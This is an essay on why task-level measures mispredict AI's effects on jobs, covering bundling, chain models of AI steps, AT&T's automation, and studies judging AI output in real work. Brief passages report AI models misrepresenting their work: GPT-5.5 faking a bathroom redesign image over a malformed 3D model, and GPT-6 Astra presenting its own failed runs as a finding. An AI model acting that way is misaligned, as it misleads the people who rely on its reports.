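Some bundles exist because of habit or law. If a rule requires a doctor to sign every scan, the job stays whole even if separating the tasks would be cheap. A critic commenting on Silicon Continent argued that licenses and liability rules are policy choices, which governments can change. That makes bundling a weaker basis for long-term employment forecasts. Because habit or law can keep a job whole, its survival is sometimes no evidence of what AI can do.

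The same critic objected more fundamentally that AI able to remember context between sessions and handle unpredictable requests would itself make tasks cheap to separate. Garicano largely accepts this argument. In his July talk he called unbundling, not automation, the real threat to workers, because falling coordination costs would let AI take more tasks and leave people with little of their original jobs.

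Serôdio replies in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that better AI does not solve every coordination problem. Some information is private, such as how hard somebody is working or whether a company will keep a promise, and a more intelligent system doesn't automatically learn it. Serôdio also cites a finding that workers hide more of their knowledge when they learn their employer will use it to train AI. This reply is convincing for managers and negotiators but less so for the data scientist, because much of the context she relies on is in files and messages her employer already owns.

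A job whose tasks are hard to split apart may also be easy to automate as a whole. If one AI system can do every task in the job, it keeps the context from one task to the next, and handing any single task back to a person costs more than leaving it with the AI. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell shows that automating the first few of a set of closely related tasks may add little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds much more. In his example, a programmer may save no time when AI writes her code, but save the full 40 hours once it can also debug the code.

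## How do firms reorganize work around AI, and what does that do to forecasts?

As Trammell's programmer illustrates, the value of automating one piece of work depends on who does the pieces next to it. Demirer and colleagues turn this into a theory of how firms use AI. Their theory requires knowing the order in which people do their work, which O*NET leaves out.

### One check for several steps

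In this theory, a firm makes its product through a fixed sequence of steps. A step is the smallest unit of work, which other economists would call a task. A person can do a step without AI, or AI can augment or automate it. When AI automates a step, it passes the result straight to another AI step. Consecutive AI steps with a single human check at the end form a chain. For example, if the data scientist checks only the report, fetching the data, building the pipeline and drafting the report form one chain.

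Suppose she spends *t* minutes on each attempt, writing the request and checking the result, and AI succeeds at each step *i* with probability *q*. If an attempt fails, she asks for another. Her expected time on a chain of *k* steps is

$$T=\frac{t}{q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_k}$$

The denominator is a product like the one in Kremer's model, so each extra step makes the whole chain more likely to fail. But *t* doesn't depend on the chain's length, because she checks only the last step.

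As a made-up example, suppose each attempt takes 10 minutes of her time. She can fetch the data herself in 8 minutes, and AI succeeds at fetching it 70% of the time. The pipeline and the report would each take her an hour, and AI succeeds at each 90% of the time.

| Who fetches the data | Fetching | Other AI steps | Her total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does | 8 | 10 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 12.3 | 20.3 minutes |
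| AI, with its own check | 10 / 0.7 = 14.3 | 12.3 | 26.6 minutes |
| AI, as part of the chain | 0 | 10 / (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 17.6 | 17.6 minutes |

In the arrangement that takes the least of her time, AI does the fetching, because attaching it to the chain adds only 5.3 minutes and doing it herself takes 8. The usual rule in task models, that each task goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, would wrongly leave fetching with her, because handing that task alone to AI would take 14.3 minutes of her time. Even an AI that never failed would not change that result, since one check takes 10 minutes.

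The result is sensitive to how long she spends checking. A report built on the wrong data can look good, so she might inspect it more carefully if she had not fetched the data herself. If that raised her time per attempt from 10 minutes to 12, the full chain would take 21.2 minutes and she would go back to fetching the data herself. The formula also assumes that she recognizes every failure and that retries are independent.

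### When the firm can also change the jobs

Demirer and colleagues distinguish the short run, when jobs and wages are fixed and AI can only save time, from the long run, when the firm can also change which tasks each job includes. Broad jobs require the firm to pay for all of a worker's skills all of the time, but dividing the work into narrower jobs adds time lost in hand-offs between workers.

One of their examples, expressed in dollars, has two steps. The first takes four hours at $20 an hour, and the second takes two hours at $40. Handing the work over takes the first worker another five hours, so two specialists cost $260. One person with both skills would avoid the handoff but earn $60 an hour, so the six hours of work would cost $360. The firm therefore hires two specialists.

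AI then helps with both steps, so each takes two hours and needs only a $20 skill. Two workers would now cost $180, mostly because of the hand-off, while one worker with both skills costs $160. The firm therefore combines the two jobs into one, even though AI has automated neither step.

The second step in this example takes two hours with or without AI, but AI makes it easy enough for a less skilled person to do. In another of their examples, AI makes the work slower. An expert who earns $50 an hour does a step in five hours, for $250. A less skilled worker at $10 an hour needs eight hours to get a good result from an unreliable AI, for $80. An exposure index based on whether AI can halve the time would score this step zero, even though using AI would save the firm $170.

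### Why equal exposure can lead to unequal use

The order of a job's steps also affects how much time AI saves. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has ten steps that each take a person five minutes. AI always succeeds at five of them and succeeds at the other five only 10% of the time. The job's exposure is 50% whatever order the steps come in, even though the time saved varies with the order.

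| Arrangement | One-minute check | Four-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Easy and hard steps alternate | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| All the easy steps come first | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |

The worker has to check AI's output five times if easy and hard steps alternate, but only once if the easy steps come together. The order makes little difference when checking is quick, but when each check takes four minutes, AI saves 21 minutes if the easy steps are together and 5 if they alternate.

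Demirer and colleagues call a job fragmented if the steps suited to AI are scattered through it. They compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, examples and slides in one block before class, so AI could do them as a chain. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions. But fragmentation may only delay automation. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to take over tutoring once systems can run an entire session well enough.

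### Do people use AI for neighboring steps?

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined about 18,000 O*NET tasks with human ratings of exposure and Anthropic's records of the tasks people used Claude for. They counted 2,347 tasks as done with AI and the rest as manual. The manual group included 1,017 tasks that appeared in the records but whose details Anthropic had all filtered out.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, put the tasks in order. When the researchers tried ten other prompts, the resulting orders agreed on about 80% of task pairs on average, and the main findings held. This shows the model is fairly consistent, but it could still make the same mistakes under every prompt.

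The theory predicts that AI steps will cluster together, and they did. The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long, at the extreme end of the results from 1,000 random reorderings. But that average also means that more than half of the runs were a single step. The records show which tasks people used Claude for, but not whether one request covered several of them. Two people who separately asked for help with neighboring tasks would produce the same pattern as one person who asked for help with both at once.

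A step should also be more likely to involve AI when the steps next to it do. The researchers tested this with 10,708 tasks, using O*NET's categories to compare similar work across occupations. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a step was to involve AI if a nearby step did. Every column controls for the step's own exposure and the number of steps in the occupation.

| Nearby step that involves AI | No further controls | Within broad occupation groups | Within the same kind of work |
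|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| Just before | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Just after | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Two steps after | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With controls, the effect of immediate neighbors shrinks by half or more but remains statistically significant, while the effect of more distant steps disappears. Short chains would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if GPT-5-mini tended to put similar tasks next to each other, since AI would then be good at both. Demirer and colleagues do not claim that the relationship is causal. When they looked only at tasks that people mostly handed over to Claude, excluding those that people worked on with it, the effects were smaller and often not significant.

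The evidence on fragmentation is weaker. The researchers measured it by merging neighboring exposed steps and dividing the number of remaining pieces by the original number of steps. If two neighboring steps out of five are exposed, four pieces remain and the index is 0.8. Among occupations with the same exposure, the share of AI steps was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower when the index was 0.1 higher, a difference of two pieces in a job with 20 steps.

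That result depends on counting steps for which AI would need extra software. With a stricter index, which counts only steps that a chatbot alone could speed up, the effect was not statistically significant. The broader index also falls when a job has more neighboring steps that need extra software, but the regression controls only for exposure to a chatbot alone. So some of the apparent effect of fragmentation may come from how many steps are exposed rather than how they are arranged.

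### Why steady progress can produce sudden change

As AI improves, the cost of any one arrangement of work falls gradually, but a firm's costs can start to fall much faster when it switches to a different arrangement. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a short step that needs an expert and is hard for AI, and a long step that needs less skill and is easy for AI. AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its success rate on the easy step. Its success rate on the hard step is that number raised to the sixth power.

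The table applies their cost formulas at several levels of quality. The last column is a simple forecast that assumes savings rise in proportion to AI's average success rate.

| AI quality | Average success on the two steps | Cheapest arrangement | Actual cost | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | Two specialists without AI | 18 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 26% | AI helps with the easy step | 14.0 | 13.9 |
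| 0.7 | 41% | AI helps with the easy step | 12.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 53% | One less skilled worker checks a chain | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 72% | One less skilled worker checks a chain | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 100% | One less skilled worker checks a chain | 2 | 2 |

The forecast overestimates the firm's savings when the average score is 41% and underestimates them when it is 72%. Extrapolating from recent experience would be worse. An observer who saw costs fall by only 1.1 as the score rose from 26% to 41% might conclude that better scores hardly matter, but costs then fall by 8.7 as the score rises to 72%, nearly four times as much per point.

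The firm switches to the chain at a quality of about 0.77, when AI still fails at the hard step four times out of five. The chain is still worthwhile because a cheaper worker can keep asking the AI until it succeeds, which takes about six attempts. That worker has to recognize a correct result despite being unable to do the hard step. If checking needed the expert's skill, the switch would come at about 0.88 under the same formulas. A forecaster would therefore need to know who can check the work as well as how often AI gets it right.

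Firms will reach their thresholds at different times, so the economy as a whole may change more smoothly than any one firm. The theory does not show how much more smoothly, because its economy-wide version lets firms differ in how well they use AI but assumes they all choose the same arrangement.

### Why AT&T took most of a century

The firm in this theory switches as soon as a new arrangement becomes cheapest. Real firms can take much longer. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T replaced the operators who connected telephone calls. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch for this in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or finish mechanizing its network until 1978.

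Telephone operators connected calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The task was narrow, but AT&T had built the rest of its business around the operators who did it. They also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. To let callers dial for themselves, AT&T had to replace telephones, reissue directories, rewire exchanges, teach customers to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. It also had to match letters to the numbers on the dial, because callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name.

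In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a firm benefits from using the same technology for tasks that interact. If that benefit is larger than the saving from automating one task, the firm will not automate that task alone, even if the machine is free. It waits until automating the whole set is worthwhile.

Interdependence helps explain the 30-year delay before AT&T's first dial telephones, but early mechanical switches also weren't good enough. Trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings, and the switches took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. Feigenbaum and Gross don't establish how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

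They attribute the next 60 years mainly to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so operators became very expensive in big cities but stayed affordable in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least begun to switch, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

AT&T's monopoly could also have slowed the switch to automatic exchanges. Britain and Australia were about as slow, opening their first automatic exchanges in 1912 and closing their last manual ones in 1976 and 1991. But both had state-run telephone services, so the comparison doesn't show whether competition would have sped up the switch.

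A task-based forecast made in 1920 would have been right that machines could connect calls, but it would have given little indication of when they would. Even in 1940, after most of the redesign was done, a warning at congressional hearings that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years" was almost four decades early. When cities of up to 100,000 people switched to mechanical service, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics rose. The remaining operators handled work such as long-distance and emergency calls.

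### The productivity J-curve

In a related pattern called the productivity J-curve, productivity seems to stall or fall when firms adopt a major technology and rises later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attributed this to mismeasurement. Firms that adopt such a technology also invest in things like new processes and training, which national accounts measure poorly. At first, some of their effort goes into these uncounted assets instead of goods to sell, so official figures understate productivity growth. Later the assets help produce goods, and the figures overstate it. When they adjusted for the uncounted investments that accompany computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

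Productivity can also fall when firms adopt AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that American factories initially became less productive after adopting AI. These factories also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut workers, which suggests they were going through a costly reorganization. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average. That result leaves out the adopters that did not survive, so it may overstate what a typical factory can expect. The data also predate ChatGPT's release, so they cover industrial systems rather than today's AI agents.

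Demirer and colleagues present their theory as an explanation for the J-curve. It explains why large gains might come late, but it can't explain the initial fall, because the firm in their model reorganizes at no cost and better AI never makes it worse off. The fall comes from the costs of reorganizing, like those at AT&T and in the factories.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because a technology that will raise productivity in five years and one that never will can both lower it now. Someone who cites the J-curve to explain disappointing results should be able to point to the investment that is supposed to produce the later gains, as McElheran and colleagues could with robots and unfinished goods.

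### Could firms reorganize faster this time?

Some technologies need little reorganization. Feigenbaum and Gross note that farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could grow it much as they had grown other corn. They cite fraud detection as a use of AI that fits into existing work in the same way. The AT&T case is a poor guide to such uses.

Reorganizing work around AI is also easier in some ways than reorganizing it around a mechanical switch. A firm can try AI on one team without rewiring a building, and AI can often work with the emails and files that people already use. It can also do several related tasks. AT&T would have had much less to redesign if its switches could have timed calls, written bills and answered callers' questions. Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it could repeat the procedure in the next city. A software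 vendor could similarly spread a successful arrangement among its customers, probably faster.

Other differences could make AI adoption slower. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and spent decades testing it, and few firms that adopt AI are in that position. Rapid progress in AI may also discourage firms from redesigning their work if they expect a better system to make the new design obsolete within a year.

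New firms can avoid much of the transition by designing their work around AI from the start. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that the changes AI requires cause friction "particularly for established firms." Similarly, independent telephone companies had less to change than AT&T and adopted mechanical switching earlier. But they also had a stronger reason to adopt it, because many of their early installations were in rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock.

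Being new doesn't guarantee that a firm will use AI well, though. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of about 28,500 factories, only 22.8% used any AI in 2021, and that structured management of production was one of the best predictors of use. A startup has no old process to dismantle, but its new one may not be well run. It also has to win customers before it can affect many jobs. If new firms do turn out to use AI best, forecasts based on established firms could miss the change until those firms start losing business.

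## How does AI do when its output is judged as part of real work?

A firm can't reorganize around AI until someone there accepts what the AI produces. Most of the scores discussed so far come from tests that give AI a prepared task and grade the result outside the job it belongs to. Several research groups have also had people judge AI's output as they would a colleague's or a freelancer's. Those scores are usually much lower, for reasons that differ from study to study.

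Suppose AI writes the data scientist's monthly sales report and her manager rejects it. The manager could have any of these complaints:

| What is wrong with the report | Cause | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| It includes a region that the company sold in May, which nobody told the AI | Missing context | Background information |
| It counts sales before returns, though this company always subtracts them | Unstated standards | Written rules or past reports |
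| Two charts have the wrong labels, which the AI would have corrected if anyone had pointed them out | No chance to revise | A comment from the manager |
| The forecast is wrong, and explaining the problem doesn't help | Inability | A better AI system |

Missing context, unstated standards and the lack of a chance to revise all result from separating a task from the job around it, so they directly support the criticism that task scores ignore bundling. Inability doesn't support this criticism, because an AI system that can't forecast sales would also fail a fair test of forecasting. If it passed the test, that suggests the test was too easy or the grading too lenient.

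### Code that passes its tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests grade each solution. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects, who decide which changes go into them, reviewed 296 AI solutions, 265 of which had passed the tests. The solutions came from five models, ranging from the mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the second half of 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

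Maintainers sometimes disagree about good work too. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even on this adjusted scale, the models scored about 32% with the maintainers, 24 percentage points lower than their score of about 56% on the automated tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the work that passes the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjustment is fair only if maintainers are as inconsistent about AI's code as they are about people's.

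The maintainers rejected some contributions because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. These failures, which the tests had missed, count as inability. Other contributions worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which were standards the AI hadn't been told about. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of contributions from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only in code quality. An acceptance rate can therefore stay flat while the work gets much closer to acceptable.

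The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore says that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what AI can do, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. But the study also favored AI, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a contribution include its own tests.

The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading models are included. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current systems.

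METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, gives an idea of how long it takes to fix AI-written code that passes tests but isn't ready to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its contributions and thought none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the original tasks.

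If those rough estimates are right, a contribution that nobody would accept could still save a developer up to two-thirds of the work. Writing the request, reading the code and discarding failed attempts would reduce that saving. Both projects have unusually strict rules about documentation and testing, so the same code might need less repair in other projects.

### What happens when people can correct the AI

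METR ran randomized trials to find out whether AI saves developers time overall when they work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The recorded times include writing instructions, waiting for the AI and correcting its work, which benchmark scores don't measure.

In the first trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

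| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 who had taken part before | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial's results are unreliable because developers held back the tasks that suited AI best. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably led more of them to refuse.

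Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, so it would save 4.5 hours out of 20, or about 23%. But if the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to say how long any one task took. This is a problem for task-level measurement in general, because the time spent on a single task no longer has a clear meaning once people reorganize their day around AI.

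Feedback doesn't always fix AI's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI. One was to write a newsletter article from survey data he supplied. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and left out some survey questions. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. Claude added the graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

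Ho thought that Claude struggled more with analyzing the data, making graphs and knowing his preferences than with writing. By his account, then, Claude fell short both because it didn't know some of his standards and because it couldn't do some of the work, and revision fixed only part of the problem. This is one person's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, but it is a reason not to assume that a few comments would have closed the whole gap in METR's study.

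### Whole projects from the freelance market

Mistakes by AI on whole freelance projects are harder to blame on missing context. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They include product designs, animated videos, floor plans and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

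At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Manus would have scored about half as high on an index weighted by project value.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score had risen to about 16% by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best current system would probably score higher.

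Some of the increase may come from a better setup. The newer models had up to 24 hours for each project and access to more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved results but doesn't say by how much. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50, because it costs more to run. So the sixfold rise is good evidence of what AI products can now do, but it doesn't show how much the underlying models improved.

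The professional who did each project supplied the brief and files, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that these were sufficient. Many of the early failures were also obvious enough that a client could reject the work without relying on unwritten standards. In about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents, 46% of the products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some products in more than one group. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes.

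Most of this gap therefore seems to come from models being unable to do the work, so it doesn't directly support the argument about bundling. It does show that a model's scores on software and writing poorly predict how well it does animation or architecture.

The projects also give little support for measuring ability by task length. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

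A high automation rate wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs either, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that scores higher on the index to be more useful in practice, but they think the projects are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate an entire digital profession.

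### When an AI grades the work

Expert judgment is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and compares them. The researchers adjusted the agent until it matched the human scores for older models, then used it to evaluate two newer ones.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
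| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but more than doubled the scores of the new ones. To catch bad work, it would have to open the files in professional software and inspect them, and AI is weak at that too. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Anyone who opened the actual 3D model would have seen that it was malformed.

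Automated grading can thus make progress look faster than it is. Here, the automated judge's scores would have shown a rise from about 3% to 19%, while human evaluators found a rise to about 8%.

### Requests that don't mention the problem

The detailed requests in *GDPval* average 337 words and come with about one file each. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks in healthcare and finance. Its requests are much shorter, averaging 49 and 81 words, but they come with about 20 to 26 files per task. Some of the files are irrelevant, out of date or in conflict with each other. Each task would take a professional roughly 14 to 17 hours on average.

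In one of them, a colleague at a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop the day's reports from going to a new client. The colleague doesn't mention, and presumably doesn't know, that somebody entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the files but missed the $25.7 million error. It found two other pricing mistakes, which together understated the fund's value by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports until someone fixed those mistakes. It wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

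An attempt passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist, typically around 50 items. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

Passing requires meeting every item, which is a severe standard. A professional who met each of 50 items 98% of the time would pass only 36% of the time, if the misses were independent. Finley and colleagues give no human pass rate, so we can't tell how far 24% is from an ordinary professional's performance. When meeting 90% of the items is enough, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 62% of attempts in healthcare and 58% in finance. But that standard can be too lenient, because the items have equal weight. An attempt could find the $25.7 million error, give bad advice about when to release the reports, and still pass.

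Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, grades the output against the checklist. Checking memos and spreadsheets for specific items should be easier for it than judging a 3D model, but the Center for AI Safety's experience is a reason to have humans grade the output too.

Reviewers checked that the files for each task were sufficient, so the AI had the information it needed, but it had to work out which facts mattered without asking anyone. In one medical task, a clinician planned to send a patient home with a diagnosis of Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial paralysis, even though the chart pointed to a possible torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause, but decided, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary."

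The model apparently had the medical knowledge but misjudged what the clinician wanted. Clinicians generally expect a colleague to speak up about a possible stroke without being asked. An instruction to challenge the diagnosis might have produced a better answer, but a similar instruction probably wouldn't have helped with a fault the model never noticed, like the share price. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without a hint. Comparing scores on DAYJOB and *GDPval* wouldn't separate them, because the grading and difficulty also differ.

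Hidden problems also make repeated attempts less useful. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a finance task costs about $11, far less than 17 hours of a professional's time, so an employer could afford to run it many times. But somebody would then have to pick the best result. The colleague at the fund administrator would have trouble doing so, since a memo that finds two real mistakes looks like careful work even if it misses others. To be sure it missed nothing, somebody would have to go through the prices again, which is most of the job.

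### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI extended Ho's experiment to other people's work. They gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

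The models tended to meet the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding. A person would have to notice the mistake and run the experiment again, however good the rest of the write-up was. Mistakes like this reflect inability, but others were closer to failures to meet unstated standards. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's simpler style.

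Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Even the best benchmark scores therefore didn't mean that a model could do this work to the standard of Epoch's staff. But the tasks were few and came from a single organization, so the same models might do better elsewhere.

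The result also depends on which tasks stay in the test. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the remaining tasks. The headline result could therefore be zero even if Epoch were steadily automating its work, one task at a time.

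Ho had expected something similar for his own job. In February he estimated that AI would have even odds of managing each of his three tasks by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. He did not expect to lose his job at that point, because the bottleneck would move. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions. If AI wrote better questions than they did, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups. A list of tasks drawn up beforehand might not include those skills, because people often don't discover a bottleneck until they reach it.

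Because the bottleneck moves, it's risky to predict the end of a job from the date when AI can do the job's best-known tasks, but the job may still end. Ho guessed, in a piece published by Epoch AI, that he would spend a few years supervising AI systems and working around their odd weaknesses before they could do his whole job.

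## Have task measures predicted what happened to workers and productivity?

Economists can't yet check Ho's guess about his own job, but they can study workers whose tasks computers took over decades ago. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand, while inventory clerks compiled inventories and computed prices. Computers could do all of this, so both occupations would have had similarly high exposure scores. Autor and Thompson found in *Expertise* (2025) that the two occupations then moved in opposite directions.

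| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly wage, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly wage, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for workers. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that required training, while inventory clerks still had to count, stock and weigh goods, which almost anyone can do. When a job loses its easier tasks, the remaining work is more specialized, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Pay falls when a job loses its harder tasks, because more people can do it.

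Removing an easy task from a job can disqualify some workers. A clerk who was poor at solving problems could once make up for it by recording transactions quickly, until computers took over that task.

These two occupations could have diverged for other reasons, such as the growth of warehouses, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English but typical of one field, such as plumbing or engineering. This rating measures vocabulary rather than difficulty, but it predicted which occupations paid more.

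Across these occupations, losing expert tasks was associated with lower wages and higher employment relative to the rest of the economy, while losing inexpert tasks was associated with higher wages and lower employment. Occupations that lost tasks overall also tended to shrink, so a simple count of lost tasks would have partly predicted changes in employment but missed much of what happened to pay.

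Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated change predicted the direction of the occupation's wages over the next four decades, so the approach has some value for forecasting. Their explanation for falling employment is less secure because they assume that customers buy much more when prices fall. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only a limited amount of accounting.

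### Winners and losers in the same job

Pay can also diverge among people in the same occupation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lawyers divide their time equally between processing documents and advising clients. The first produces $120 an hour with documents and $60 with clients, and the second the reverse, so both earn $90. If AI takes over the documents and both lawyers only advise clients, the first earns $60 and the second $120. If the first then leaves for a job that pays $75, average pay in the occupation is a third higher than it was before AI, even though the lawyer who left earns less.

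Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modeled this process. They sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 groups and used work histories and wages from a long-running American survey to estimate how good people are at each group. Only 2% of occupations had one group that took up more than half of a worker's time, so in most occupations at least half of the work would remain if AI took over one group.

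In their projection for language models, office workers who are best at processing information leave their jobs and lose pay, while colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into office jobs because AI now does the part they were bad at. The projection shows why average pay in an exposed occupation is a poor guide to what happens to its current workers. However, it holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, and it is not evidence that any of these changes have happened.

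Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for similar effects in hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. Postings fell by an average of 6.1% after ChatGPT's release in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the more skilled ones. The rise was slight over the first two and a half years, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). The clerks' wages changed much more, but over 38 years.

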